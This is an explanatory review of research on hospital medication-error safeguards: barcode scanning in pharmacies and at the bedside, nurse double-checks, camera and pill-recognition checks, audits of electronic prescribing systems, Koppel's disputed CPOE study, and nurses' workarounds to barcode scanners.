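At the end of 2003, the hospital that Poon and colleagues studied put a barcode on every dose in its pharmacy. Technicians began scanning drugs as they filled orders, and a pharmacist still checked their work. A research pharmacist inspected 115,164 doses that pharmacists had approved before the change and 253,984 approved after it, so the study measured the errors that pharmacists missed.

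Scanning cut the share of doses with any error from 0.88% to 0.57%. The errors it was meant to stop, which were expired drugs and the wrong drug, strength or form, fell from 0.37% to 0.06%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 0.51% both before and after scanning for the other errors, which were wrong quantities and missing or mistaken warning labels.

The results also depended on how the pharmacy used its scanners. It had three arrangements for different groups of drugs.

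| Arrangement | Errors that scanning was meant to stop | Those that could have injured a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Staff scan every dose | 96% fewer | 97% fewer |
| Staff scan one dose per batch, and a machine directs them to the right compartment | 93% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Staff scan one dose per batch, taken from shelves stocked by hand | 60% fewer | 2.4 times as many |

With the last arrangement, a single scan approved the whole batch. If two drugs were mixed up on a shelf, a technician could scan one correct vial and send several wrong ones with it. Some technicians also pasted in barcode numbers instead of scanning, a workaround that a later section covers. After the change, the observers found 13 potentially life-threatening errors of the targeted kinds. All 13 came from this arrangement and involved powerful intravenous drugs, including heparin.

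Errors fell by 60%, but the hospital learned from the researchers' ratings of potential harm that this arrangement was not a success. The hospital then disabled pasting, limited technicians to one order per trip to the shelves, and asked the software company to require a scan of every dose.

The study had no comparison group, and its observers knew its purpose. The hospital also reorganized its shelves and procedures when it introduced the scanners, so the improvement can't be credited to the scanners alone. Still, a fall of more than 90% is hard to attribute to observers' expectations.

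Cina's 0.75% dates from before barcode scanning, which few American hospitals used at the time. According to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*, the share of US hospitals using barcodes to check dispensing rose from 5.7% in 2002 to 61.9% in 2017. Bedside scanning spread even faster, from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016.

### Scanning at the bedside

Poon and colleagues later observed nurses in hospital units before and after the units began scanning bar codes at the bedside. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) reports fewer errors in both transcription and administration after the change. Jessurun and colleagues, summarizing later research, put the typical fall in administration errors at 30–60%.

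Their own study in Rotterdam found a smaller reduction. The hospital introduced bedside scanning along with a robot that packed mainly oral drugs in single barcoded doses. Before the change, nurses made at least one error in 19.5% of 1,490 doses, not counting doses given at the wrong time. Afterwards, they did so in 15.8% of 1,630 doses. Potentially harmful errors fell much more steeply, from 44 to 5.

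Some of the fall in harmful errors may have had other causes. Nurses ran incompatible intravenous drugs together 21 times before the change and 3 times after it. Neither the scanner nor a robot for oral drugs would prevent that mistake, so something else on the wards had probably also improved.

Nurses scanned the drug for only 56% of doses and the patient's wristband for 14%, which may explain why total errors fell so little. Scanned doses had a lower error rate than unscanned ones (13.0% against 19.5%). Forgotten doses account for part of this gap, because a nurse who forgets a dose doesn't scan it. Without them, the rates are roughly 12.7% and 16.0%.

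Scanned doses had fewer errors of some types but more of others. Nurses gave a drug that nobody had ordered in 0.7% of scanned doses and 2.8% of unscanned ones, and the wrong form of a drug in 0.3% of scanned doses and 2.4% of unscanned ones. Errors of technique were more common with scanned doses (7.0% against 4.9%), and most of these errors involved giving a drug too fast. The software could recognize the wrong product but did not check the number of tablets, so a nurse could scan one tablet correctly and then give two.

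Barcode scanning can also miss an earlier error. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that if the pharmacy puts the right label on the wrong drug, the bedside scanner reads the label and reports a match. Mislabeling was the most common cause of barcode-related errors reported to one national program in the summer of 2006.

Scanners cannot detect a wrong order that is carried out as written, and most researchers who study scanners do not count these errors either. Jessurun's team, for example, defined an error as a departure from the order or from the rules for giving the drug. The 30–60% reductions therefore apply to nurses' own errors and do not show how many prescribing errors nurses catch.

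### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. At the children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues observed, the required second check was almost never independent and had no clear effect on errors. According to *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

When the second check was optional, nurses asked for one for 26% of doses. *Let me double check or maybe let me not*, a summary from PCHSS, the Australian research center where Westbrook works, reports 29 errors per 100 of these doses and 37 per 100 of the others. The gap may be partly because more careful nurses asked for checks, but a check may also work better when a nurse asks for it because she has doubts than when policy requires it for thousands of doses.

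Other observational research leaves it unclear whether double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of these linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy.

Experiments avoid the bias that arises when clinicians choose whether to check, and two have reached opposite results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks of a simulated patient's drugs. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs reported a planted error, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. The difference favors double-checking, but the numbers are small, and most pairs in both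 groups missed the error.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, tested the stricter form of double checking that safety organizations recommend, in which each nurse checks everything separately. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the researchers report that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. They attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it.

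That is strong evidence against double-checking if the 10% refers to the errors each pair found together. If it refers to each nurse separately, a pair could still find more errors than one nurse working alone. For example, if a nurse working alone finds 60% of errors and each member of a pair finds 54%, the pair finds 79% (1 − 0.46 × 0.46), assuming they miss errors independently. The gain would be smaller if both nurses tended to miss the same errors.

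Researchers in England have registered a 12-month study of replacing many routine double checks with a careful single check at three NHS trusts. It will test whether the change is practical, without randomly assigning wards.

### Cameras

A barcode scanner can check a drug's package but not what the nurse or doctor does with its contents. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (2026) describes a camera for operating rooms meant to fill this gap. As the wearer draws up a drug, software reads the labels on the vial and the syringe and checks that they match. In a test with 165 draws from the wrong vial and 253 correct ones, the reported detection rate was 99.6%, with false alarms on 1.2% of correct draws.

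Wrong vials made up 39% of that test and would be far rarer in an operating room. If one draw in 1,000 came from the wrong vial, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would produce about 12 false alarms for each real error. (The number of draws fits the published percentages only if the two are the other way round, which would mean about four false alarms.)

The arithmetic is more favorable for filled prescriptions, because errors are more common there. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (2026) cites image-recognition models that identify pills with more than 98% accuracy. If such a model had checked the 140,755 doses in Cina's study and judged 98% of both right and wrong doses correctly, it would have missed about 100 wrong doses, compared with the pharmacists' 1,059. It would also have raised about 2,700 false alarms and nearly 5,000 correct ones. However, some of the errors in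 that study would not show up in a picture of a pill, and the models may be less accurate in a busy pharmacy than on test images.

Machines that also pick the pills are at an earlier stage of development. *Design and Validation of a Cyber–Physical Medication Dispensing Platform* (2026) describes a robot that uses a camera to verify what it dispenses. The robot succeeded in 86% of 80 laboratory trials and never dispensed a wrong pill. Eighty trials are too few to show that it is safer than a person. A machine with a true error rate of 3.6%, the same as Cina's technicians, would have about a 1 in 19 chance of dispensing no wrong pills in 80 trials.

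## Prescription audits before and after computerization

A prescription audit, unlike a pharmacist's log or a test with planted errors, checks real orders for errors whether or not anyone caught them. Pharmacists from outside the hospital read every drug order on a ward while doctors still write on paper, and again after the ordering software goes live. They also note which errors the staff had already corrected.

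Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, which covered 3,291 admissions at two teaching hospitals in Sydney between 2006 and 2010. Hospital A introduced software from Cerner on one ward for older patients, while three other wards stayed on paper. Hospital B introduced a competing product, MedChart, on a psychiatric ward and a cardiology ward. Three pharmacists who worked for neither hospital reviewed the charts every day.

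The auditors sorted the errors into two groups. Procedural errors are faults in how an order is written, such as a missing dose, an illegible drug name or a breach of the legal rules for prescriptions. Clinical errors are faults in the treatment itself, such as the wrong drug, dose, route or time. The auditors also rated how badly each error could hurt the patient, from 1 to 5. An error rated 3 or higher counted as serious, meaning it was likely to cause a longer stay, surgery or a lasting loss of function.

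The auditors also judged whether each error made after the switch was system-related. They classified an error this way only if another cause, such as not knowing the drug, was unlikely. For example, they included orders for a drug that was unrelated to the patient's illness but next to a likely choice in the menu. Sometimes they tried to re-create an error in the software to see which steps could have led to it.

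### How prescribers went wrong with the software

Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013), in *The safety of electronic prescribing*, analyzed the 629 admissions that followed the switch. The auditors had found 1,164 prescribing errors in them, nearly two per admission, and classed 493 (42.4%) as system-related. For the same admissions, the 2012 paper reports 1,029 errors, 358 of them system-related. Both figures are lower by 135, which is the number of system-related timing errors in the 2013 paper, and the 2012 paper lists no errors of that kind.

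Other researchers had already described errors of this kind. The most famous description is a list of 22 types by Ross Koppel and colleagues, which the next section covers. The Sydney audit added a count of how often each mechanism occurred.

| Mechanism | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the wrong item from a menu | 214 | 43% | A doctor specified a 75 mg dose of a transplant drug but chose a 50 mg capsule |
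| Failing at a new task that the software requires | 158 | 32% | A doctor ordered a daily antibiotic at 3 p.m. and left the default time, so the first dose was due at 8 the next morning |
| Editing a preset order | 104 | 21% | A doctor started from a preset order for a cream when the patient needed mouth drops |
| Constructing an order | 17 | 3% | A doctor ordered a heart patch that releases 10 mg a day and added a comment giving 50 mg |

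A single wrong choice could cause several errors. One doctor meant to order mouth drops of nystatin, an antifungal, at 1 mL four times a day. The doctor instead chose the preset order for the cream, which was at the top of a long menu, and edited it to 10 mL every four days. The form, dose, route and frequency were all wrong.

Many of the new tasks existed because the software could not handle some orders. At Hospital B, insulin and the blood thinner warfarin stayed on paper, and doctors had to enter an electronic reminder that the paper order existed. Neither product had a good way to record both when to apply a skin patch and when to remove it. In one of the most dangerous errors, a doctor who meant to stop warfarin instead stopped a separate order for the drug's target range, and the patient received another dose.

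The two products led to different mistakes. Doctors using MedChart usually built each order piece by piece and chose an unsuitable strength 106 times, compared with 5 times on the Cerner ward. Doctors using Cerner usually started from a preset order and chose the wrong route 27 times, compared with once at the MedChart hospital. The doctors' knowledge of drugs would not easily explain this pattern, so it is good evidence that the software's design influenced the errors.

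It is less clear which design was safer. Westbrook and colleagues report that MedChart generated selection errors at four times the Cerner rate, and suggest guiding doctors toward preset orders. But the figure of four is an odds ratio, which compares selection errors as a share of each product's system-related errors. Per 100 admissions, there were 38 selection errors with MedChart and 22 with Cerner. Cerner had more system-related errors overall (101 against 71 per 100 admissions), and the two hospitals treated different kinds of patients. The auditors also found eight cases at the Cerner hospital in which the preset order itself contained an error.

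Both hospitals responded to the results by moving common choices to the top of long menus, changing some default times and correcting the faulty presets. The makers of MedChart began showing preset orders on the first prescribing screen. The audited versions of the systems are therefore out of date, but the method of classifying errors is still in use.

Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, expanded the classification after reviewing 1,696 errors at a children's hospital. They kept the categories of selection, construction and editing errors and added or reorganized four others: faults in the system's setup, opening the wrong patient's record, ways of working that differ from paper, and using paper and electronic orders side by side. About a quarter of the system-related errors had more than one mechanism. For instance, a doctor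 might pick the wrong item from a menu and then make a mistake in the dose calculator.

The reviewers first looked up how the prescriber had built the order. They then entered it in a test copy of the software to see which menu items were nearby and what the software filled in by default. Two reviewers working separately agreed fairly well on which errors were system-related (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In one disputed case, the prescriber had used the wrong weight for a child. One reviewer thought this was an order-entry error, but the prescriber had correctly copied an outdated weight from the emergency department's notes, so the error was not system-related.

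The definition leaves out errors that the software could have stopped with a warning but did not, so the 42.4% covers only errors that the Sydney systems probably helped to cause.

### What the ward staff noticed

Ward staff had noticed only 66 of the 493 system-related errors (13.4%) before the auditors recorded them. Hospital pharmacists found 34 and other staff found 32. Of the 11 potentially serious errors, staff had noticed three. A nurse spotted an order to give salt solution as an epidural (into the space around the spinal cord) instead of into a vein. A doctor spotted an inhaled asthma drug ordered as an injection. Only an auditor noticed an order to inject a stomach drug into a joint.

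Many orders never had a pharmacist's check, so the 13.4% doesn't measure how often such a check detects an error. Pharmacists visited these wards during weekday business hours, and nurses could give a drug before a pharmacist had seen the order. In American hospitals, where review before the first dose is nearly universal, pharmacists would have had a chance to catch more of the errors. The paper doesn't report how many of the 493 wrong orders a pharmacist reviewed, so readers can't calculate the detection rate.

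Staff probably also caught some errors that the audit counted as unnoticed. The auditors sometimes reached a chart before the ward pharmacist did. They could recognize a catch only if it left a trace in the record, so they would have missed a nurse who saw an odd default time and gave the drug at the right time. But some errors are invisible to both staff and auditors. If a doctor clicks on the wrong drug and it happens to suit the patient's condition, the order looks correct.

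Recorded detection rates are low for prescribing errors in general, as well as for system-related ones. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, searched the records of a children's hospital for signs that staff had noticed clinical prescribing errors of any cause. They found such signs for 9.3% of errors with paper ordering, 15.4% in the first weeks of electronic ordering and 17.3% a year later. Staff may have become better at catching errors, or the electronic record may have kept better evidence of their corrections. The Boston investigators' figure of 48% is not comparable with these, because they questioned staff daily and left out harmless errors.

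### Which errors the software prevented

In the 2013 paper, errors fell from 406 per 100 admissions with paper prescriptions to 185 with the two software systems. The 185 include 78 errors that the systems generated, so the systems prevented about 299 errors per 100 admissions, as the body of the paper explains. The summary lists 220 errors prevented and 78 generated, but the 220 is the net reduction.

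This makes the software look even better, but separating procedural from clinical errors changes the result. The table combines the counts from the two papers, expressed per 100 admissions. Small differences are due to rounding.

| | On paper | With software | Prevented | Generated | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural errors | 303 | 25 | 278 | 0 | 278 fewer |
| Clinical errors | 102 | 160 | 21 | 78 | 58 more |
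| All errors | 406 | 185 | 299 | 78 | 220 fewer |
| Serious errors of either kind | 25 | 14 | 13 | 2 | 11 fewer |

About 93% of the prevented errors were procedural. The software displays every order as typed text and can require a dose and a route, so it nearly eliminated unclear and incomplete orders. It generated almost four times as many clinical errors as it prevented.

Many of the added clinical errors were minor. Only 11 of the 493 system-related errors (2.2%) were potentially serious, compared with 17% of the clinical errors that doctors made on paper. Some timing errors were very small. At Hospital B, the software scheduled morning drugs for 8 a.m., but a local rule required doctors to move the diabetes drug metformin to 7 a.m., when patients had breakfast. Leaving the default time in place counted as an error. Auditors may also have missed some clinical errors on paper because they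 couldn't read the handwriting.

The procedural errors were mostly minor too. The auditors rated about 2.5% of those on paper as serious, roughly the same share as for system-related errors. But procedural errors were so common that they made up nearly a third of all serious errors on paper. Their near disappearance accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in serious errors.

### The missing comparison wards

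The estimate that the software prevented 299 errors is right only if the error rate on paper would otherwise have stayed the same. This can be checked at Hospital A, where total errors fell by 66% on the ward with the software and by 11% to 20% on the three comparison wards that stayed on paper. The changes on the paper wards were small enough to be due to chance, so the software probably caused most of the fall in total errors at Hospital A.

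Hospital B, which supplied 465 of the 629 admissions after the switch, had no comparison ward because its installation plans changed. This hardly matters for procedural errors, which fell by 94% there, because a training campaign or change of staff is unlikely to have caused so large a drop. Clinical and serious errors changed much less, so other events at the hospital could have contributed to those changes.

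Westbrook and colleagues compared serious errors on all three software wards with those on Hospital A's paper wards. The rate fell by 44% on the software wards and by about 17% on the paper wards. But serious clinical errors alone fell by 23% and 21% respectively, and neither change was statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that electronic ordering removes dangerous ambiguities from orders, but weak evidence that it stops doctors from choosing dangerous treatments.

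Neither system had much decision support at the time. Hospital A's showed warnings only for allergies and the most severe drug interactions, while Hospital B's had its interaction warnings switched off. Hospital B's system did warn about duplicate treatments, and duplicate-treatment errors there fell by 70% (not counting system-related ones). These errors did not change on Hospital A's software ward and fell by 38% on its paper wards. More decision support might have prevented more clinical errors, though doctors override most warnings.

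Audits elsewhere also found the largest reductions in procedural errors. *The impact of transition to a digital hospital on medication errors* reports that the share of orders with a procedural or administrative error fell from 32.1% to 1.3%. Dosing errors also fell, from 32.3% of orders to 14%, so software may reduce them more than the Sydney audit suggests. The share of orders linked to a severe adverse drug event stayed at 2.6%.

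Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues (2015), in *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found an even larger drop in errors on an orthopedic unit in Paris, from 30.1% of prescribed drugs to 2.4%. Nine-tenths of the errors on paper were unclear orders or orders with no route or dose, and all of these disappeared, but duplicate orders rose from 0.4% to 1.8%. The researchers counted a dose as wrong only if it didn't exist or was hard to make up from the available products, so their audit would have missed an ordinary tablet prescribed at twice the right dose. The unit also began having a pharmacist check every order when the software arrived, so the software can't be credited with the whole drop.

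### A children's hospital over four years

Auditors in Sydney began collecting data between 10 and 28 weeks after each ward's switch, when doctors had had time to learn the software. The children's hospital study also covered the first days after the switch. In 2016, the hospital moved nine wards to electronic ordering over 11 weeks, in a sequence that Westbrook and colleagues assigned at random. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, some wards used paper while others used the software in most weeks, so the comparison does not depend on a single date.

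During the first 70 days, the overall rate of clinical errors did not clearly change (rate ratio 1.05, range 0.92 to 1.21), but the rate of potential ADEs rose by 62%. Without adjustment for the children's ages and for changes over time, clinical errors rose by 21% and potential ADEs by 33%.

A panel then looked for actual harm and found 11 injured patients from the paper period and 10 from the first 70 days of the software. The rate of errors that caused harm was about 1.5 per 1,000 orders in both periods. There were too few cases to show whether the software made injuries more or less common. The panel also had only medical records to work from, and if nobody had tested a child for side effects, it usually assumed there had been none.

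Interviews with doctors and nurses suggest that the early weeks were difficult because staff were inexperienced with the system, some functions were awkward, and paper and electronic orders were in use together. All prescribers had completed training, but a classroom lacks the interruptions and time pressure of a ward. Some doctors corrected an order by entering a new one and then forgot to stop the original, leaving the patient with two active orders.

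A year later, after adjustment, clinical errors were 36% less common than they had been on paper, but potential ADEs had only returned to about their former level (rate ratio 0.93, range 0.72 to 1.19). No wards still used paper by then, so the one-year result is only a before-and-after comparison.

Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, followed the same hospital for four years. They looked only at errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. The table gives unadjusted rates per 100 electronic orders.

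| | First 70 days | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-related errors | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Other errors | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| System-related share | 31% | 26% | 43% |

By the fourth year, the rate of system-related errors was no longer clearly different from the rate in the first weeks. Raban and colleagues conclude that these errors do not disappear with experience, and they point to the new doctors who arrive every year and to hospitals' poor information about which software problems are most common.

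The system-related share was highest in the fourth year, mainly because other errors had more than halved since the first weeks. The total of 2.6 is about 30% below the rate of 3.7 on paper. This comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for differences between the patients and leaves out orders that stayed on paper after the switch. Still, it suggests that the hospital gained more in the long run than the one-year results showed.

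In the first 70 days, system-related errors made up 13 of the 14 errors that reviewers thought could have killed a child. Many came from ways of working that paper did not require. For example, two doctors can have the same chart open at once, and if one doesn't refresh the screen before ordering, she won't see what the other has just prescribed. On a paper chart, the earlier order would be on the page.

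In 2021, researchers used a test copy of the current software to re-enter the orders behind all 428 system-related errors. The software had a safeguard against about a third of the errors, usually a preset order or similar guidance. The safeguard was a hard stop in only 10 cases.

### Error rates and patient harm

*How effective are electronic medication systems in reducing medication error rates* (2020), a review that Westbrook also worked on, covered 18 before-and-after studies. The reviewers rated only two as strong. Nine of the ten studies of prescribing errors found fewer errors with electronic systems, but they counted errors so differently that the reviewers could not combine their results. Three studies of administration errors showed a combined reduction of 23%.

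Five studies measured actual harm. Their combined risk ratio was 1.22, meaning slightly more harm with electronic systems. The uncertainty range was 0.18 to 8.38, so the true effect could be anywhere from an 82% reduction to an eightfold increase. The studies found no reduction in harm, but they were far too imprecise to detect even a large one.

A newer review, *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, reports a 15% lower risk of medication errors with electronic tools, mainly decision support. Randomized trials give better protection against other changes in a hospital than before-and-after audits do. But the result is about errors, so it does not settle the question of harm. (The published range of 0.70 to 0.94 is not centered on the estimate of 0.85 in the usual way, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.)

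### Having a pharmacist enter the order

Most of the errors in these audits began when a doctor entered an order alone. Some Australian hospitals now have a pharmacist and a doctor agree on the treatment when a patient arrives. The pharmacist enters the orders, and both sign them. Lloyd, McCarthy and colleagues studied this arrangement in the emergency department of a Sydney children's hospital that already had electronic ordering (*Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People*, 2026).

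One study of children admitted to hospital compared three successive years, with 103 to 126 patients in each. In the first year, a pharmacist typically listed the child's home medicines about 27 hours after admission. In the second, a pharmacist in the emergency department made the list within about three hours, but doctors still entered the orders. In the third, pharmacists and doctors entered the orders jointly. The share of patients with at least one error fell from 70.6% to 50.8% and then to 5.8%. The share with an error that a panel rated as high or extreme risk fell from 39.7% to 23.8% and then to 1.9%.

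Most errors were home medicines missing from the hospital orders. A few errors were extremely dangerous, including a hundredfold overdose of a transplant drug. Patients in the third year took a median of six home medicines, twice as many as in the other years. Staff therefore had more chances to leave one out, which makes the low error rate more impressive.

The study's definition of an error probably exaggerates the benefit. The researchers counted unexplained differences between the pharmacist's list of home medicines and the orders. In the third year, pharmacists were responsible for both, so the two were likely to agree. If a pharmacist left a medicine off the list and therefore never ordered it, the omission would not have counted as an error. A fairer test would have someone else make a second list without seeing the first.

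The study was not randomized, and the hospital hired more pharmacists during these years. It covered only children whom a pharmacist saw during working hours. Lloyd and colleagues did not measure actual harm or record which errors staff caught before they reached a patient.

If the benefit is real, it comes from making fewer errors rather than catching more of them. But neither the pharmacist who entered an order nor the doctor who helped plan it can check it independently, so a hospital that adopts this arrangement would still need a second pharmacist to review the orders.

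## Ward observation and interviews on errors the systems invite

The Sydney auditors started from a wrong order and inferred the clicks that had probably produced it. Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had earlier studied such errors by watching clinicians use the software and asking them what went wrong. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a 750-bed teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004. Doctors there had ordered drugs since 1997 on a system called TDS, which had mostly single-color screens in a pre-Windows style.

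Koppel began by interviewing 14 junior doctors about stress and the sources of prescribing errors, and the ordering system unexpectedly emerged as one of the sources. He then ran five focus groups, interviewed nurses, pharmacists, senior doctors and managers, followed doctors and nurses at work, and watched pharmacists review orders. The team used the answers from each method to form questions for the next. They also surveyed the interns and residents who regularly ordered drugs, and 261 of them, nearly 90%, responded.

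From this evidence, Koppel and his colleagues listed 22 types of error risk. They called 10 of these information errors, which arise when the facts a doctor needs are missing, scattered or held in another computer system. The other 12 come from flaws in the interface, where the software's rules don't fit the way people work. The groups overlap. For example, a doctor might have to open as many as 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, which contributed to risks in both.

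### How the screens misled doctors

The TDS screen listed doses in the units the pharmacy stocked. If a drug's usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked it in 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg. A doctor who seldom prescribed the drug could take this for the usual or lowest effective dose and order a half or a third of what the patient needed. Later checks are unlikely to stop such an order, since the dose looks ordinary and matches the package.

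A single slip could lead a doctor to place an order for the wrong patient. The software listed patients alphabetically instead of by room or medical team, so people with similar names appeared next to each other in small type, and a doctor in a hurry could open the record above or below the right one. Some of the screens that followed did not show the patient's name, which made the mistake harder to notice. An order could also go to the wrong patient if a doctor used a terminal where a colleague was still logged in.

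Changing a dose carried a different risk, because the doctor had to enter the new order and cancel the old one separately, and the old one might be several screens away. If she moved a patient from a dose every eight hours to one every six and forgot to cancel the old order, the patient was due seven doses a day instead of four. Doctors at the Sydney children's hospital made the same mistake more than a decade later, with newer software.

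Some patients missed antibiotic doses because the renewal reminder was in the wrong place. The hospital approved most antibiotics for three days at a time. On the second day, staff put a renewal sticker on the patient's paper chart, but doctors worked mainly on the computer, which gave no warning. When doctors missed the sticker, the order lapsed and the patient went without the drug until someone noticed. Some gaps continued indefinitely because nobody could tell whether a doctor had stopped the antibiotic on purpose.

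A team might decide in the evening that a patient should have a drug "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. If the intern entered the order after midnight and still chose "tomorrow", the patient got the drug 24 hours late.

The software also displayed allergy notices only after a doctor had entered the order, when going back was a nuisance, and some doctors ignored them. Doctors told the researchers that the late notices encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, but when a doctor relies on that review, the order gets one check instead of two.

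### How often doctors met these problems

The questionnaire asked about the previous three months. The table adds up the published answers.

| What the doctor reported | At least once | At least a few times a week | At least once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% | 10% |
| Used the screen to find the dose range of an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% | 14% |
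| Canceled a drug hours late because of scattered displays | 51% | 22% | 10% |
| Saw an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment | 83% | 40% | 13% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% | 10% |
| Was unsure what drugs a patient was on because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% | 23% |
| Ordered late because the system was down | 84% | 47% | 13% |
| Had trouble specifying a drug or ordering an unlisted one | 92% | 55% | 24% |

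The paper's summary claims more than these figures support. It says three-quarters of the doctors had observed each of the risks, "indicating that they occur weekly or more often". On average, about three-quarters had met each problem in the table at least once in three months, but the share who met a problem weekly ranged from 22% to 55%. The questionnaire also covered only 10 of the 22 risks.

These percentages also can't be converted into error rates. Ten doctors may have seen the same antibiotic gap. Reading a dose off the screen does no harm if the dose happens to suit the patient, and a doctor who is unsure whose record is open will often check. But a doctor who ordered for the wrong patient and never found out had nothing to report. The answers about system failures are the best supported, because the system's manager confirmed that it crashed for at least 15 minutes two or three times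 a week.

Interviews and observation are much better for learning how errors happen than how often. If a resident explains that she mistook the stock size for the standard dose, and a researcher has seen the screen that displays the stock size, the mechanism is hard to doubt. A prescription audit might record the same order only as "wrong dose". But finding out how many orders go wrong this way requires checking a known number of orders.

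### The dispute over the study

Eclipsys, the vendor of TDS, objected that the researchers had studied a first-generation product at a single hospital. Chin (2005) reported in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* that the company had stopped selling TDS in the late 1990s and that the hospital replaced it with a newer Eclipsys system in 2004. According to California Healthline's *CPOE Study Draws Strong Reaction From Medical, IT Community*, one consultant called the study "disingenuous at best" for examining software that the hospital was about to throw out. The director of AHRQ, which funded the research, also warned against generalizing from one hospital and one product to the whole industry.

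The most thorough critic was David Bates, who had helped lead the Boston study of 1993 and sat on the Philadelphia project's advisory committee. Bates (2005), in *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors*, objected mainly that the researchers had measured perceptions of errors instead of errors, and had not counted the errors that the software prevented. They therefore could not tell whether the hospital had more or fewer errors with the software. At his own hospital, researchers had counted both the errors the software caused and those it prevented, and found a net fall of more than 80%. He acknowledged that the effect on injuries was much less clear.

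Bates also argued that much of the trouble had little to do with the software, and that the hospital could have corrected the misleading doses itself. His own hospital had run into many of the same problems years earlier and had made thousands of changes to its system after installing it.

Koppel and his colleagues had admitted most of these limits in the paper, including that they could not compare the software with paper ordering and that their survey concerned the likelihood of errors, not injuries. Koppel said he strongly supported electronic ordering. His answer on the age of the system was less convincing. He told California Healthline that the hospital had continually updated TDS, but in Baker's *Health IT Should Accept Criticism* (2005), a column defending the study, he could not recall any improvements during the two years of research. The paper had also stated that there was no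 reason to think TDS worse than other systems, yet Koppel agreed with Chin that many newer ones lacked problems of that severity, though he added that they brought errors of their own.

To answer the objection that the findings came from only one hospital, Baker cited figures from a national reporting program. In 2003, 84% of its 570 hospitals and other facilities named computer entry as a cause of error. The problem was therefore probably not limited to Philadelphia, although the "computer entry" category does not distinguish confusing screens from simple typing slips.

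Later research supports each side on a different point. The Sydney audits of two unrelated products found the kinds of errors Koppel described, which is good evidence that the mechanisms were not limited to an old system. But the audits also did the count Bates had asked for and found that errors fell overall, though the gain came from clearer orders.

### What nurses do when the barcode won't scan

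Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied barcode scanning at five American hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They define a workaround as a departure from the rules or the designers' intentions, usually because the system or the routine around it works badly. They shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29, sat in on hospital meetings, and read a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

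| What the nurse does | What prompts it | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a copy of the patient's barcode from a doorjamb, cart, clipboard or her own sleeve | The wristband is damaged, missing or covered, or going to the bedside takes too long | The check that this is the right patient |
| Scans one package several times for a dose of several tablets | The pharmacy sends the dose in separate packages | The check that every package holds the same drug and strength |
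| Leaves the computer cart in the hall and takes only the scanner into the room | The cart is too big for the room or plugged into a hall outlet | The warning on the cart's screen |
| Takes tablets out of their packages and scans the loose barcodes together | Scanning each package separately is slow | The label on any tablet the patient doesn't take |
| Records a full dose after giving part of it | Correcting the record takes extra steps | An accurate record of the dose |
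| Mutes the scanner | The beeps may disturb patients | The audible warning of a wrong drug or patient |

In one case, some drug packages would not scan because someone had covered the barcode with a hospital label reminding staff to scan it.

A copied barcode is especially hard to detect afterward. Suppose a nurse wears the barcodes of several patients on her sleeve. She scans the one for Mr. Adams, the software finds that the drug matches his order, and she gives the drug to Mr. Brown. The log shows a match, so anyone who later used it to measure how well nurses followed the rules would count this as a success.

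The logs record overrides, in which a nurse charts a drug without a confirming scan. Nurses overrode the drug scan for 10.3% of the drugs they charted and the patient scan for 4.2% of the patients. For about three-quarters of the drug overrides, the only reason they gave was that the barcode would not scan. For most of the rest, they reported a missing or damaged barcode. These are the nurses' own explanations, and "won't scan" is easy to give in a hurry. Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or harm, and they warn that the entries do not show how common each workaround was.

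They also report a benefit that critics of scanning tend to leave out. In one year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 mismatch warnings, nearly four for every 1,000 scans of a drug or patient. If nurses overrode scans all year at the rate recorded in the one month of logs, there were roughly 20 overrides for each of these apparent catches. A nurse there would have learned from experience that the scanner is usually wrong when it signals a problem.

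Some workarounds are reasonable. A nurse may start an intravenous drug without waking the patient to scan his wristband, or may not look for a working scanner in an emergency. But AHRQ's *Hospital processes are the usual causes for workarounds* attributes most of them to poor process design, and repeats the researchers' advice that following the rules should be easier than avoiding them.

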